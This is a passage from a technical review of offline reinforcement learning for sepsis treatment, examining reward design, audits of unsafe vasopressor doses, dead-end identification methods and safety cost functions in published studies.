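Fang and colleagues cite clinical studies in which typical doses run from 0.1 to 0.2, doses above 0.5 count as high, and doses above 0.75 are associated with increased mortality. One study found 90% mortality at doses above 1. Much of that association must reflect how sick the patients already were, because doctors give such doses when lower ones have failed. A recommendation above 0.75 is therefore not always a mistake, and the physicians chose such doses in about one window in 44. But the policy chose them more than three times as often for the same patients, which is concerning.

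The changes look worse than the doses, but the 21% figure is hard to interpret. For a dose to change by more than 0.75, it must be above 0.75 before or after the change, and each such dose can be part of at most two changes. If 7.44% of doses are that high, no more than about 16% of the changes in a full 72-hour stay could be that large. The two percentages probably have different denominators. The contrast with physicians still holds if Fang and colleagues calculated both columns the same way, but 21% should not be read as the share of all windows in which a patient's dose would change that much.

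The first two rows also show that a quarter of physicians' doses above 0.75 were no higher than 0.9. Almost none of the policy's high doses fell in that interval, which accounted for only 0.04% of all its recommendations. The rest were above 0.9, perhaps clustered at the top of the range it could choose from.

### How much of this the reward explains

The SOFA-only reward allows both faults because it does not directly penalise a very high dose or a sudden change. But it also does not directly reward choosing 1.0 over 0.2. For the policy to choose the higher dose, the program must have estimated that it would lead to lower SOFA scores later. The records contain little support for that estimate, because physicians rarely gave such doses, and mostly to patients who were doing badly.

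Poor offline learning is a likely cause of the bunching at high doses. If the second network overestimates the value of doses beyond the well-recorded range, training will push the proposed dose to the limit. This explanation is an inference from two rows of a table, but experiments elsewhere show that the learning method can have an effect this large.

*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) compared two algorithms with the same reward, using records of 1.3 million clinic visits by people with type 2 diabetes. Double deep Q-learning, like DDPG, was designed for programs that can try out their choices. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of treatments that the records do not support. Double deep Q-learning's choices matched doctors' in 1.5% of visits, and conservative Q-learning's matched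 in 62.5%.

The two algorithms also differed in safety. One guideline forbids starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of diabetes drug, in patients whose kidney function is below a set level. Double deep Q-learning broke this rule in 11.9% of the visits where it applied, compared with 0.4% for conservative Q-learning and 0.2% for doctors. Both algorithms used the same reward, so the reward cannot explain the gap between them.

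Diabetes clinics differ greatly from intensive care, and Nambiar and colleagues report no result for double deep Q-learning in sepsis. In a related sepsis comparison, they trained conservative Q-learning with a reward based only on survival or death, then trained it again on records resampled so that rare treatments appeared more often. The second set of policies recommended the highest doses of both fluid and vasopressors more often, even though the reward was the same.

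A learned policy can also favour vasopressors when its reward does not include SOFA. According to Riachi and colleagues, the AI Clinician, which was trained on 90-day survival, would have given these drugs 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the clinicians. These figures count any dose, so they are weak evidence about extreme doses.

Some evidence does suggest that the reward is responsible for the unsafe doses. Fang and colleagues trained a different algorithm that learns from whole sequences of treatment, and report that it also failed to eliminate these doses without a cost function. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians' own records contain such doses, so a policy that copied physicians perfectly would also recommend them.

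Researchers could settle the question by training DDPG and a conservative algorithm, once each with the SOFA-only reward and once each with a survival reward, then running the same dose audit on all four policies. If DDPG gave high doses under both rewards and the conservative algorithm gave them under neither, a new reward would not be enough to remove them. On present evidence, most plausibly, errors in offline learning pushed the doses up and nothing in the reward stopped them.

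Checking for undertreatment is as important as checking for overdosing. An upper limit on the dose would have caught the DDPG policy but missed the 2017 policy of Raghu and colleagues, which undertreated the sickest patients.

A single project can produce both tendencies. Peng and colleagues built two policies from the same sepsis records. A neural network trained by Q-learning tended to treat aggressively. The other policy found the 300 recorded states most similar to the patient's and copied the doses given to the patients who had survived. It tended not to treat, and Peng and colleagues suspected this was because the survivors had been healthier to begin with and had needed less treatment.

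### Checking the reward, then the policy

An audit can begin with the invented trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a more formal version, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares an expert's preferences between trajectories with those implied by a reward function. People in the study were given this measure to help them choose between two rewards, but the task was a simple simulation called Hungry-Thirsty, not a clinical one.

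Besides the two patients above, a third might have a SOFA score that falls steadily from 8 to 4. The 2017 reward gives this patient +0.5, the swinging patient 0 and the steady patient −0.1. A doctor would presumably rank the swinging patient last. The reward's ranking then matches the doctor's on two of the three pairs, and its fault is that it ranks the swinging patient above the steady one.

The next check uses real patients but still needs no new policy. Researchers calculate each recorded patient's return under the reward, sort the patients by return, and see whether mortality falls as return rises. They should compare patients with similar starting scores, because the sickest patients tend to have both low returns and high mortality, even under a poor reward.

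The most informative cases are deaths with high returns. Under the SOFA-only reward, a patient whose score falls from 14 to 12, 10 and 8 before a sudden death has an undiscounted return of +0.45. A patient who stays at 7 for eighteen windows and then goes home has a return of −3.24. Return and survival could correlate fairly well overall even if the records contained many such pairs, but reviewing the high-return deaths would reveal them quickly.

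This check finds only dangers that occurred often enough in the records. A new policy may lead patients into states that clinicians avoided, so the trained policy needs its own audit. For each drug, researchers can list the highest recommended doses, the largest dose changes between windows, and the lowest doses recommended for the sickest patients. They can then count how many recorded patients in a similar condition received each listed treatment. A high dose that only three similar patients received needs closer review than one that 400 received.

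Prescribing rules also help with this check. Nambiar and colleagues checked four of them, including the one on SGLT2 inhibitors, and counted violations only among visits where the rule applied. If they had counted over all visits, a policy that broke a rule for every eligible patient could still have had a low violation rate, because few patients were eligible.

### What clinicians find in individual trajectories

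Readers can't judge from a list of extreme doses whether each one made sense for the patient. Jeter, Josef and colleagues raised this problem with the AI Clinician in 2019, when they questioned whether it learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis. They examined the treatments it suggested for individual patients instead of relying on its estimated average performance. The AI Clinician was trained on survival alone, so this kind of check is still needed when SOFA is removed from the reward.

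*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a method for studies that learn a model of how patients respond to treatment. The model can simulate a patient's course under the new policy. Researchers pick out cases where the policy recommends unexpectedly aggressive treatment or the model predicts a surprisingly good outcome. Clinicians then examine the simulated course alongside what happened in hospital. The researchers address the problems found, train again and repeat the inspection.

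When Ji and colleagues applied this to earlier work on sepsis, they found that the model was biased towards predicting discharge and that the policy favoured high vasopressor doses, possibly because few patients had received them. The model also predicted that some patients would be discharged without first coming off vasopressors, which is clinically implausible because a patient whose blood pressure depends on a continuous infusion is not ready to go home.

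None of these problems would lower the policy's estimated return, and the bias towards discharge would raise it. Anyone who has worked on a ward would spot the third problem, but a programmer looking at average returns would have no reason to suspect it. The preference for high doses resembles the DDPG result, and Ji and colleagues likewise suggest sparse data as a possible cause.

A simulation by Oberst and Sontag, which Riachi and colleagues describe, shows why surprisingly good predictions deserve attention. Oberst and Sontag modelled a sepsis patient with four vital signs, including blood glucose. They generated 1,000 trajectories under a nearly optimal treatment policy, then hid the glucose readings and diabetes status and learned a new policy from the remaining data. Three methods of estimating the new policy's performance from the records all gave high estimates, but it performed badly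 when they ran it in the simulator.

They then looked at patients who had died under the original policy but for whom the learned model predicted discharge under the new one. In one case, the new policy stopped treatment because all the visible vital signs were normal, but the hidden glucose level was dangerously low. The fault was in the state, which left out glucose, rather than in the reward. A clinician with access to the full record could have spotted it by asking why the model predicted that this patient would recover.

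Clinicians who inspect simulated trajectories are relying on a model that may be wrong, so a smooth simulated recovery is not evidence that the treatment would work. They can read only a small share of the thousands of trajectories, and searching for aggressive treatment or surprising recoveries tends to miss policies that undertreat. They must also judge whether any treatment could have saved the patient, because an extreme dose in the last hours of a hopeless illness calls for a different correction from the same dose in someone who could have recovered.

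## Identifying states from which treatment cannot save the patient

A treatment deserves blame for a death only if the patient could have survived without it. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) bases a method called Dead-end Discovery on this principle. The paper defines a *dead-end* as a state from which the patient is certain to die, whatever treatment follows. In a *rescue state*, recovery is certain if the right treatments follow, because at least one treatment leads either to recovery or to another rescue state.

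No decision can take a patient out of a dead-end, although one bad decision can take a patient out of a rescue state. Most patients are in neither state, according to Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, an account of the work for general readers. Even with the best care, their risk of death is above 0 but below 1.

### Why a penalty on the dead-end comes too late

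A designer who knew which states were dead-ends could subtract 10 from the reward for every window a patient spent in one. This penalty could not help the policy save a patient already in a dead-end, because all 25 actions there lead to death. It could even favour treatments that brought death sooner, since the patient would then spend fewer windows being penalised. Treatment can save the patient only earlier, while the dead-end can still be avoided.

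In principle, the Bellman equation passes a later penalty back to the earlier treatment choice. But hospital records show only when a patient died, and death may have become unavoidable many hours before. Discounting also shrinks the penalty as it is passed back, especially when γ is low. Fatemi and colleagues therefore drop discounting and attach the risk to the treatments that lead towards a dead-end.

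### Two copies of the decision problem

The method uses two copies of the problem with the same states, treatments and chances of moving between states. In the first copy, the reward is −1 when the patient dies and 0 at every other step. In the second, it is +1 when the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. An outcome-only reward usually combines survival and death in one number, but each copy here covers only one outcome, so its values can be read as the probability of that outcome, with a minus sign in the first copy.

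In the first copy, the rewards for a stay add up to either −1 or 0. If 30 of 100 patients die after a treatment, the average total is −0.30. The optimal action value, Q_D, assumes the best possible decisions from then on, so its negative is the lowest probability of death that any later care could achieve. Fatemi and colleagues split this probability into three parts:

$$-Q_D^*=P_D+F_D+M_D$$

P_D is the chance that treatment *a* leads straight to a dead-end, and F_D is the chance that the patient dies in the next step. M_D is the chance that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best care. In a dead-end, P_D and F_D add up to 1 for every treatment, so every treatment has a value of −1. Fatemi and colleagues also prove that any state in which every treatment has a value of −1 is a dead-end.

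The optimal value in the second copy, Q_R, is the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every stay ends in death or recovery, Q_R must equal 1 + Q_D, so the second copy adds no information when the values are exact, but it provides a check on the first copy when they are estimated.

### A limit on each treatment

Fatemi and colleagues call their safety condition *treatment security*. If a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with probability λ or more, the policy may choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. A treatment with an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end can therefore make up at most 20% of the policy's choices in that state.

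Nobody can apply this condition directly, because P_D and F_D are unknown. But M_D cannot be negative, so −Q_D is at least as large as P_D + F_D. If P_D + F_D is at least λ, then 1 + Q_D is at most 1 − λ. A policy therefore meets the condition, for every λ at once, if its probability π of choosing treatment *a* in state *s* satisfies:

$$\pi(s,a)\le 1+Q_D^*(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is the patient's best remaining chance of survival after that treatment. In the 80% example, suppose the other 20% of patients reach a state in which one in four dies even with the best care. M_D is then 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, and Q_D is −0.85. The limit becomes 15%, which is stricter than treatment security requires.

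Taken literally, the condition can also harm patients, because it limits each treatment according to that treatment's risk, even when nothing better is available. Suppose that one treatment offers a very sick patient a 30% chance of survival, the other 24 offer 10% each, and all the remaining risk comes from dead-ends. The policy can then choose the best treatment at most 30% of the time, which lowers overall survival to at most 16%. In a dead-end, the limit is zero for all 25 actions, including giving neither drug, so no policy can meet it. In their sepsis work, Fatemi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the values to raise warnings instead of setting how often a policy gives each treatment.

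### Whether avoidance needs less data

In MIT EECS's *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, Killian explains that learning what to avoid takes less data than learning what to do. Microsoft makes the stronger claim that the method "provably requires exponentially less data" than standard methods.

The paper's narrower supporting argument is that the limit remains valid if the estimates for dead-ends are exact and the other estimates are low enough. A program that stores every combination of state and treatment in a table can meet the second requirement by starting each value at −1. It then doesn't have to work out the best course of treatment for patients who are not in dead-ends. But a treatment that never occurs in the records keeps its value of −1, so the program would classify it as fatal. Fatemi and colleagues used neural networks for sepsis, and they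 acknowledge that a network that overestimates values may not meet the requirement. The proof therefore does not establish how much data the sepsis method needs.

### From a toy grid to patients

The first test of the idea used Life-Gate, a small grid in which a program must reach a "life gate" and avoid "death gates". The program receives only its position as input and can move in four directions or stay put. In the dead-end zone, its choices have no effect. At each step, it moves towards a death gate with 70% probability and stays put with 30%, so it is certain to reach a death gate eventually, though this may take many steps.

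Fatemi and colleagues stopped the training early, which left some errors in the values, but thresholds of −0.7 for the first value and 0.7 for the second still separated the dead-end zone from most other squares. A looser threshold of −0.2 could serve as an early warning. The test supports the mathematics when the program can explore the grid, but a program learning from hospital records cannot explore in this way.

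The sepsis study used 19,611 patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died, with the usual 4-hour windows and 25 actions. A *state network* compresses the sequence of 44 measurements up to the present, along with past treatments, into a state of 64 numbers. It learns by predicting the next window's measurements. Two patients with identical current readings but different histories can therefore have different states.

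The two value networks, the D-network and the R-network, take these 64 numbers and estimate Q_D and Q_R for each of the 25 actions. Because deaths are rare, Fatemi and colleagues added two final windows from patients who died to every 62 ordinary training examples. These extra examples help the networks learn but can inflate the estimated risk shortly before death, so the outputs are not reliable as exact probabilities.

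A treatment gets a red flag when its estimated Q_D is −0.25 or lower and its estimated Q_R is 0.75 or lower. A state gets a red flag when the medians of these estimates across all 25 treatments meet the same thresholds. Using the median makes the state flag less sensitive to extreme errors for rarely used treatments. Yellow flags use looser thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85.

A true dead-end has a value of −1, so a red flag at −0.25 corresponds to an estimated minimum risk of death of 25%. The theory guarantees that some threshold separates dead-ends from other states, but that threshold may be very close to −1. Fatemi and colleagues chose −0.25 because it best separated patients who died from those who survived. They chose it using histograms of the test patients, so the results below may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

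### What the flags found in sepsis

The test group contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. The table shows how often the networks raised red flags. Times are measured back from the end of each patient's record, which can be hours or even days before death.

| Hours before the end | Treatments flagged: died | Treatments flagged: survived | States flagged: died | States flagged: survived |
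|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Flags became more common as death approached and stayed rare among survivors. At 24 hours, the D-network alone flagged 1.1% of survivors' treatments. Requiring the second network to agree cut this to 0.6%, but flags among patients who died also fell, from 16.3% to 12.2%.

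If the 24-hour rates held for the whole test group, about 34 patients who died and 16 who survived would be flagged. The false alarm rate is for a single window, and a 72-hour stay has 18 windows.

The table does not establish Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. A treatment is flagged when the estimated risk after it is high, but the risk may have been just as high before it. At 24 hours before death, 10.6% of the states of patients who died were flagged, nearly the same share as for treatments. A state is flagged only if at least 13 of the 25 treatments cross the D-network's threshold. Many of the treatment flags therefore probably reflect how ill the patient was rather than which treatment the clinicians chose.

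A better test of harm compares the chosen treatment with the alternatives. Fatemi and colleagues did this for 74 patients who died and 77 who survived, all with at least 24 hours of records before their first flag and 16 hours after it. The top five treatments by estimated value scored noticeably higher than the one given, even for patients who recovered. But choosing the highest five of 25 estimates tends to favour those that are too high. The 2021 version also used double deep Q-learning, which matched doctors poorly in the diabetes comparison. Fatemi and colleagues accept that some extrapolation probably remains.

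The two groups had similar SOFA scores and estimated values before the first flag and diverged after it. Fatemi and colleagues take this as evidence that the patients who died were not inherently different. But the analysis aligns patients at the moment their estimates cross the same threshold, so those estimates would likely be somewhat similar anyway. SOFA can also miss large differences in danger, as the previous section showed.

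They also state in their introduction that the method detected deterioration 4 to 8 hours before clinicians intervened. In their results, however, the estimated values turned downwards 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, while doses of fluid and vasopressors rose sharply. Clinicians were apparently already responding, so these results do not show that a flag would have warned them earlier.

### Estimating the range of outcomes

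The original method produces one average value per treatment. In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) estimate the whole distribution of values and base the warning on its worst part. For each treatment, they draw 1,000 values from the network and average the lowest fraction α, which gives the *conditional value at risk*. With α at 0.1, this is the average of the lowest 100 values.

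The average of the lowest values can never exceed the overall mean, Q_D, so using it in place of Q_D makes the limit stricter. If the mean is −0.3 but the lowest 100 values average −0.8, the maximum probability of choosing the treatment falls from 70% to 20%. Clinicians could lower α, the fraction of values averaged, to get more and earlier warnings. Killian and colleagues also add conservative Q-learning's penalty on treatments that rarely appear in the data.

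In theory, the distribution should add little here, because the rewards over a stay can only total −1 or 0, so the probability of death determines the distribution. With exact values and α at 0.1, any treatment with a death risk of 10% or more would have a worst-case value of −1, and changing the threshold on the ordinary mean would flag the same treatments. Any practical advantage must come from the way the networks learn.

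The results fit this explanation. Killian and colleagues used hourly MIMIC-IV records of 6,188 patients, 836 of whom died. They trained four versions and measured each one's area under the curve, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as at higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing would score 0.5.

| | One value per treatment | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Without the conservative penalty | 0.663 | 0.774 |
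| With the conservative penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

Either change alone produces most of the improvement. Adding only the penalty to the original method gives 0.106 of the total gain of 0.128. Killian and colleagues report a "20%" increase in detection, which is the relative rise from 0.663 to 0.791, not an extra 20% of deaths detected.

They also report that the new version gives warnings 10 hours earlier on average. Some of this comes from raising many more flags. They list the share of test patients whom each setting never flagged, which gives the following approximate counts for 167 patients who died and 1,070 who survived:

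| Method | Died, flagged | Survived, flagged | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 | 118 | 37% |
| Distributional, α = 1 | 97 | 175 | 36% |
| Distributional, α = 0.5 | 129 | 364 | 26% |
| Distributional, α = 0.1 | 152 | 744 | 17% |

At the most cautious of these settings, the method misses only 9% of deaths but flags 70% of survivors. Only 17% of flagged patients died, compared with 13.5% of all test patients, so a flag gives a clinician very little information. The most useful improvement is at α = 1, where the method uses the ordinary mean of the distribution. At this setting, it detects 29 more deaths than the original, with almost the same share of correct flags.

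The gain also depends on tuning. When Killian and colleagues made the conservative penalty much stronger, the new method did worse than the original. The new method scored 0.702 with 75% of the training data, slightly less than with 25%, but 0.791 with all of it. More data alone seems unlikely to explain this pattern, but settings tuned to the full dataset might.

Killian and colleagues compared their method with the original and with partial versions of their own. A further comparison, with an ordinary model trained to predict death, would show whether the theory of dead-ends improves the warnings at all. Such a model estimates the risk of death under usual care, whereas Q_D is supposed to estimate the risk under the best care.

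### Whether the records can show that a patient was beyond rescue

Few outside groups have tested the method. *Raising High-Risk Awareness in Hemodynamic Treatment with Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the original method to 7,792 patients with septic shock, of whom 24.7% died. Twenty-four hours before the end of a patient's trajectory, the method flagged 8.3% of treatments for patients who died and 0.7% for survivors. Four hours before the end, it flagged 29.7% and 2.1%. The pattern is similar to that in the original study. However, Yang and colleagues chose their thresholds using the test patients, and the records come from the same Boston hospital as the original study's, so data from a second hospital would provide a stronger test.

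Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that window length affects how well ordinary sepsis policies perform, and that 1-hour and 2-hour windows gave the best overall results in one set-up. They did not study dead-ends, but thresholds chosen for 4-hour windows may not suit hourly ones. Killian and colleagues used Fatemi's yellow thresholds for the original method on hourly data, which may partly explain why that method missed 59% of deaths. The choice of thresholds cannot explain its lower area under the curve, which does not depend on a single threshold.

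A more basic problem is that the recorded state can miss how sick a patient is. Suppose that 100 patients have the same recorded state, and clinicians give a high vasopressor dose to the 20 who look worst at the bedside. Twelve of them die, compared with 8 of the 80 on a low dose. Even if the high dose saved several lives, the networks would learn a 60% risk for it and a 10% risk for the low dose. *medR* calls drawing such false lessons from survival and death "superstitious learning". Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about individual treatments, and unmeasured severity is a good reason not to.

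The shortage of alternative treatments in the records is just as serious, because a state is a dead-end only if no possible treatment can save the patient. If doctors gave patients in a certain state only three of the 25 treatments and all those patients died, the records contain no outcomes for the other 22. The median across treatments then depends mostly on the network's extrapolation.

Decisions to stop treatment make this worse. Fatemi and colleagues count the end of the record as death even when staff have disconnected life support or the patient has asked to stop treatment. They describe one patient whose estimated values fell sharply between two windows. A nursing note from the second window recorded low blood pressure after intubation, rising lactate, and a possible move to comfort care once a relative arrived. The researchers read the notes as confirmation that dead-ends exist.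 The notes support the view that the patient was extremely ill, but if families and doctors tend to end treatment in such a state, the networks will learn that it leads to death, even if some of those patients could have survived with continued care.

Patient records can rule out a dead-end, since one survivor is enough, but they can't confirm one, because a death shows only that the treatments given failed. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating a red flag as a mathematical dead-end or using it to deny anyone care. If staff withdrew treatment because of a flag, the patient's death would appear to confirm it, and the next model trained on those records would rate the state as even more likely to be a dead-end.

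## Writing penalties for dangerous treatment by hand

Clinicians can name some treatments that a policy should never recommend, even before they have determined which patients are beyond rescue. Researchers can turn that knowledge into a rule, such as a maximum dose, and penalise the policy for breaking it. They can subtract the penalty from the reward or count it as a separate cost with a limit.

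### A fixed penalty and a limit

Fang and colleagues write the version with a limit as follows, where *r* is the reward at each step, *c* is the cost and κ is the cost limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t c_t\right]\le\kappa$$

Most training algorithms maximise a single number, so they need a way to include the limit. The usual way is the Lagrangian form. If J_r and J_c stand for the expected total reward and the expected total cost, it is:

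$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\kappa\big)$$

For any fixed λ, the inner part is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward *r* − λ*c*. The program then compares the policy's expected cost with the limit κ. It raises λ if the cost is above the limit and lowers λ, though never below zero, if the cost is below it. A Lagrangian method therefore also subtracts a penalty, but adjusts its size until the policy meets the limit.

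Suppose that for one kind of patient, a moderate vasopressor dose has an expected return of 6, and a very high dose has an expected return of 10 but a cost of 1. The table shows how often the best policy would choose the high dose. In the last column, the estimated return of the high dose is 12 instead of 10, perhaps because of an error in offline learning.

| Rule | High dose returns 10 | High dose returns 12 |
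|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed penalty of 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Cost limit of 0.1 | 10% | 10% |

A fixed penalty of 5 deters the policy from giving the high dose until the expected gain from that dose exceeds 5, after which the penalty has no effect on the choice. A limit that allows the high dose for at most one patient in ten holds however large the gain becomes. Under this limit, the penalty λ settles at 4 when the gain is 4 and at 6 when the gain is 6, so the two doses score the same and the policy can mix them.

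This holds only if the policy meets the limit. A program can calculate the cost of one dose exactly, but the total for a stay depends on which states the patient will pass through, and an offline program has to estimate those from the records. If the estimate is too low, the policy can exceed the limit without anyone noticing during training. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising until the reward has almost no effect on the policy.

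### A cost with two thresholds

For sepsis, Fang and colleagues wrote the simplest cost they could justify from the clinical literature:

$$c(s,a)=\mathbb{1}[\text{fluid}>2000\text{ mL in 4 hours}]+\mathbb{1}[\text{vasopressor}>1\ \mu\text{g/kg/min}]$$

Each window receives a penalty of 0, 1 or 2. The man with pneumonia from the first section never received more than 1,500 mL or 0.15 µg/kg/min, so his treatment has a total penalty of 0.

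Fang and colleagues trained a policy with this cost using the Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes a target return and a target cost as inputs and generates doses to match. The highest vasopressor dose the policy recommended was 0.0011 µg/kg/min, whereas typical doses start at about 0.1, roughly ninety times as much. They concede that such a dose is too small to have a useful effect. For a patient in septic shock, that amounts to withholding treatment. Yet the policy scored a perfect 0% on every measure in their audit of high doses and large dose changes.

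The formula alone does not explain the collapse, because it assigns zero cost to doses of both 0.0011 and 0.9. The learning method is a more likely cause. A sequence model given a low cost target reproduces the treatment of recorded patients with low costs, and clinicians gave most patients no vasopressor in most windows. The SOFA-only reward may have contributed, since it penalises starting the drug. But the same algorithm with the same reward but no cost still recommended dangerously high doses, so adding the cost must have made a difference. Retraining the policy with several cost targets would help to show why. If moderate doses returned as the target rose, the target would be a more likely cause than the two thresholds.

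### What the two thresholds miss

Fang and colleagues blame the cost function and list several faults in it. The faults are real, but none would obviously make a policy withhold moderate doses.

One problem is that the cost does not grow with the excess. Giving 2,001 mL costs 1, and so does giving 3,000 mL, so once a policy has crossed the threshold, giving more adds no further cost. An easy fix is to charge 1 for every 1,000 mL above the threshold, so that 2,001 mL would cost 0.001 and 3,000 mL would cost 1.

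Individual tolerance is harder to put into a formula. Fang and colleagues give the example of a patient who cannot tolerate vasopressors, for whom the right maximum may be zero. Body weight causes a similar problem with fluids. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines as safety rules. These guidelines call for at least 30 mL/kg of fluid within the first three hours for patients in septic shock or with poor circulation due to sepsis. For anyone heavier than about 67 kg, that is more than 2,000 mL, so the hand-written cost would penalise the recommended treatment for many adults.

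The thresholds also have to be medically right, and every new danger needs another rule. For example, the cost function has no rule for sudden dose changes, so a jump from no vasopressor to 0.95 adds no penalty. A policy could give 0.95 in every window without penalty, although Fang and colleagues count any dose above 0.75 as unsafe in their own audit.

The cost limit matters as much as the formula. Fang and colleagues also tried the hand-written cost with three other algorithms. For two of them, COptiDICE and BCQ-Lagrangian, they list a cost limit of 10 and trajectories of at most 10 windows. If the limit applies to the plain sum of costs, a policy could break one of the two rules in every window and still comply. The limit would then hardly restrict the policy, and weak results would be little evidence that the cost function is flawed.

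### Sudden dose changes

Fang and colleagues also gave the medical background to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and asked it to design a cost. It kept both thresholds and added a third term:

$$\mathbb{1}\big[\text{vasopressor}-\text{previous vasopressor}>\text{change threshold}\big]$$

As printed, the term covers the missing hazard only when the dose rises, because a fall makes the difference negative. Cutting a patient's dose from 0.9 to zero in one step would incur no penalty, even though the blood pressure could collapse. Taking the absolute value of the difference would fix this. Fang and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on changes in general, so the omission may be a mistake in the formula.

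The dose audit did not include the GPT-4 version, so there is no direct evidence that the extra term reduces jumps. On the other measures, the GPT-4 version does better than the hand-written cost with some algorithms and worse with others.

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) worked on the same hazard four years earlier in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They criticise learned policies for setting the vasopressor dose from the patient's current state alone. A recommendation of 0.5 µg/kg/min is a small reduction for a patient already on 0.6 but a fivefold increase for one on 0.1. A policy must receive the previous dose as an input to learn which doses would incur a penalty for sudden large changes.

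Any rule of this kind is somewhat crude because the records used here keep only the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour window. Raising the dose in twenty small steps over four hours would produce the same two recorded doses as raising it all at once. The rule penalises both, and it would also discourage a fast increase for a patient whose blood pressure is falling quickly. Shorter windows would distinguish these cases better than a different threshold would.

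### Hazards defined by clinicians

A dose threshold does not account for the patient's condition. Safety engineers usually start from possible harms to the patient instead. They map how staff would use the system, list what could go wrong, and turn each hazard into a requirement the policy must meet.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) took this approach with the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Their team, which included three of the AI Clinician's original developers, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis resuscitation. According to *Rewards and reprimands*, a University of York blog post about the project, the team's clinicians looked for "unquestionably dangerous" choices, namely extreme underdosing or overdosing of fluids or vasopressors. The team then changed the AI Clinician's reward to discourage those choices. The post explains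 that they focused on extremes because doctors agree that more fluid harms a patient who already has too much, even though nobody may know the ideal dose for a particular patient.

Wu and colleagues adapted these hazards into two rules for vasopressors. Extreme underdosing means giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid when mean arterial pressure is below 55 mmHg. Extreme overdosing means giving a high vasopressor dose when the pressure is above 95 mmHg. Both rules consider the patient's blood pressure as well as the treatment, so the same high dose can be acceptable at 50 mmHg and unsafe at 100 mmHg.

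The underdosing rule also addresses the fault that the two-threshold cost allowed. A policy that never gave vasopressors would break the rule whenever it also gave a severely hypotensive patient little fluid. But the rule is lenient, because a medium amount of fluid satisfies it. It also does not apply to the man with pneumonia, whose pressure was 58 mmHg in his first window, so the choice of treatment for patients like him still depends on the reward.

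*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), a simulation study, considers the objection that such definitions are subjective. It accepts that sepsis resuscitation has no ground truth and that a dose far from the average might be right for some patients. Its unsafe examples were meant to look inappropriate to most clinicians, and an independent panel of intensive care doctors checked them. This is reasonable protection against one person's opinion, but it works best for extreme cases, because a rule closer to ordinary practice is more likely to forbid a treatment that some experts would defend.

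### Ten points for breaking a guideline

Wu and colleagues put a fixed penalty into the reward of SepsisAgent, a language model that proposes doses, uses a learned simulator to predict the patient's response, and then prescribes. The reward gives +15 for survival and −15 for death, adds the 2017 terms for SOFA and lactate, and subtracts 10 for violating sepsis guidelines. The guidelines include giving early fluid to patients with poor circulation and starting a vasopressor if blood pressure stays below 65 mmHg after fluids. The total is then multiplied by 0.1 and clipped to between −2 and 2.

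Without the SOFA and lactate terms, the possible totals are:

| | Patient survives | Patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| One violation | +0.5 | −2.0 |

The penalty can outweigh a substantial gain in survival. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of survival if treatment follows the guideline and a 75% chance if it departs from the guideline once. The expected score is 0 for following the guideline and −0.125 for departing from it, so training favours the treatment with more deaths. If the patient would certainly die under the guideline, however, a departure that raises the chance of survival by the same 25 percentage points scores −1.375 against −1.5, so training favours the departure.

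The difference arises because the cut-off at −2 halves the penalty for patients who die. Wu and colleagues do not specify whether the penalty applies to each violation or once per stay. If it applies to each, every violation after the first adds no further penalty for a patient who dies.

The finished agent followed the guidelines in 97.95% of its decisions, compared with 94.76% for clinicians and 78.00% for the language model before training. Most of the improvement came before the penalty was introduced, when two stages of training on worked examples raised adherence to 96.89%. Reinforcement learning with the penalty added about one percentage point, but that stage changed several things at once, so even this gain may not be due to the penalty.

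The rate of extreme underdosing or overdosing fell from 2.75% to 0.51% during the first two stages and to 0.22% after the last. Wu and colleagues never trained the agent on the two rules that define these extremes, so the drop is better evidence of safety than adherence to rules it had been trained to follow. The test is not fully independent, though, because an agent that starts vasopressors below 65 mmHg will seldom leave a patient at 50 mmHg without them.

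### Limits on the patient's condition

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, set limits on the patient's condition rather than on the dose. They add a cost when blood oxygen saturation falls below 92% or urine output falls below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

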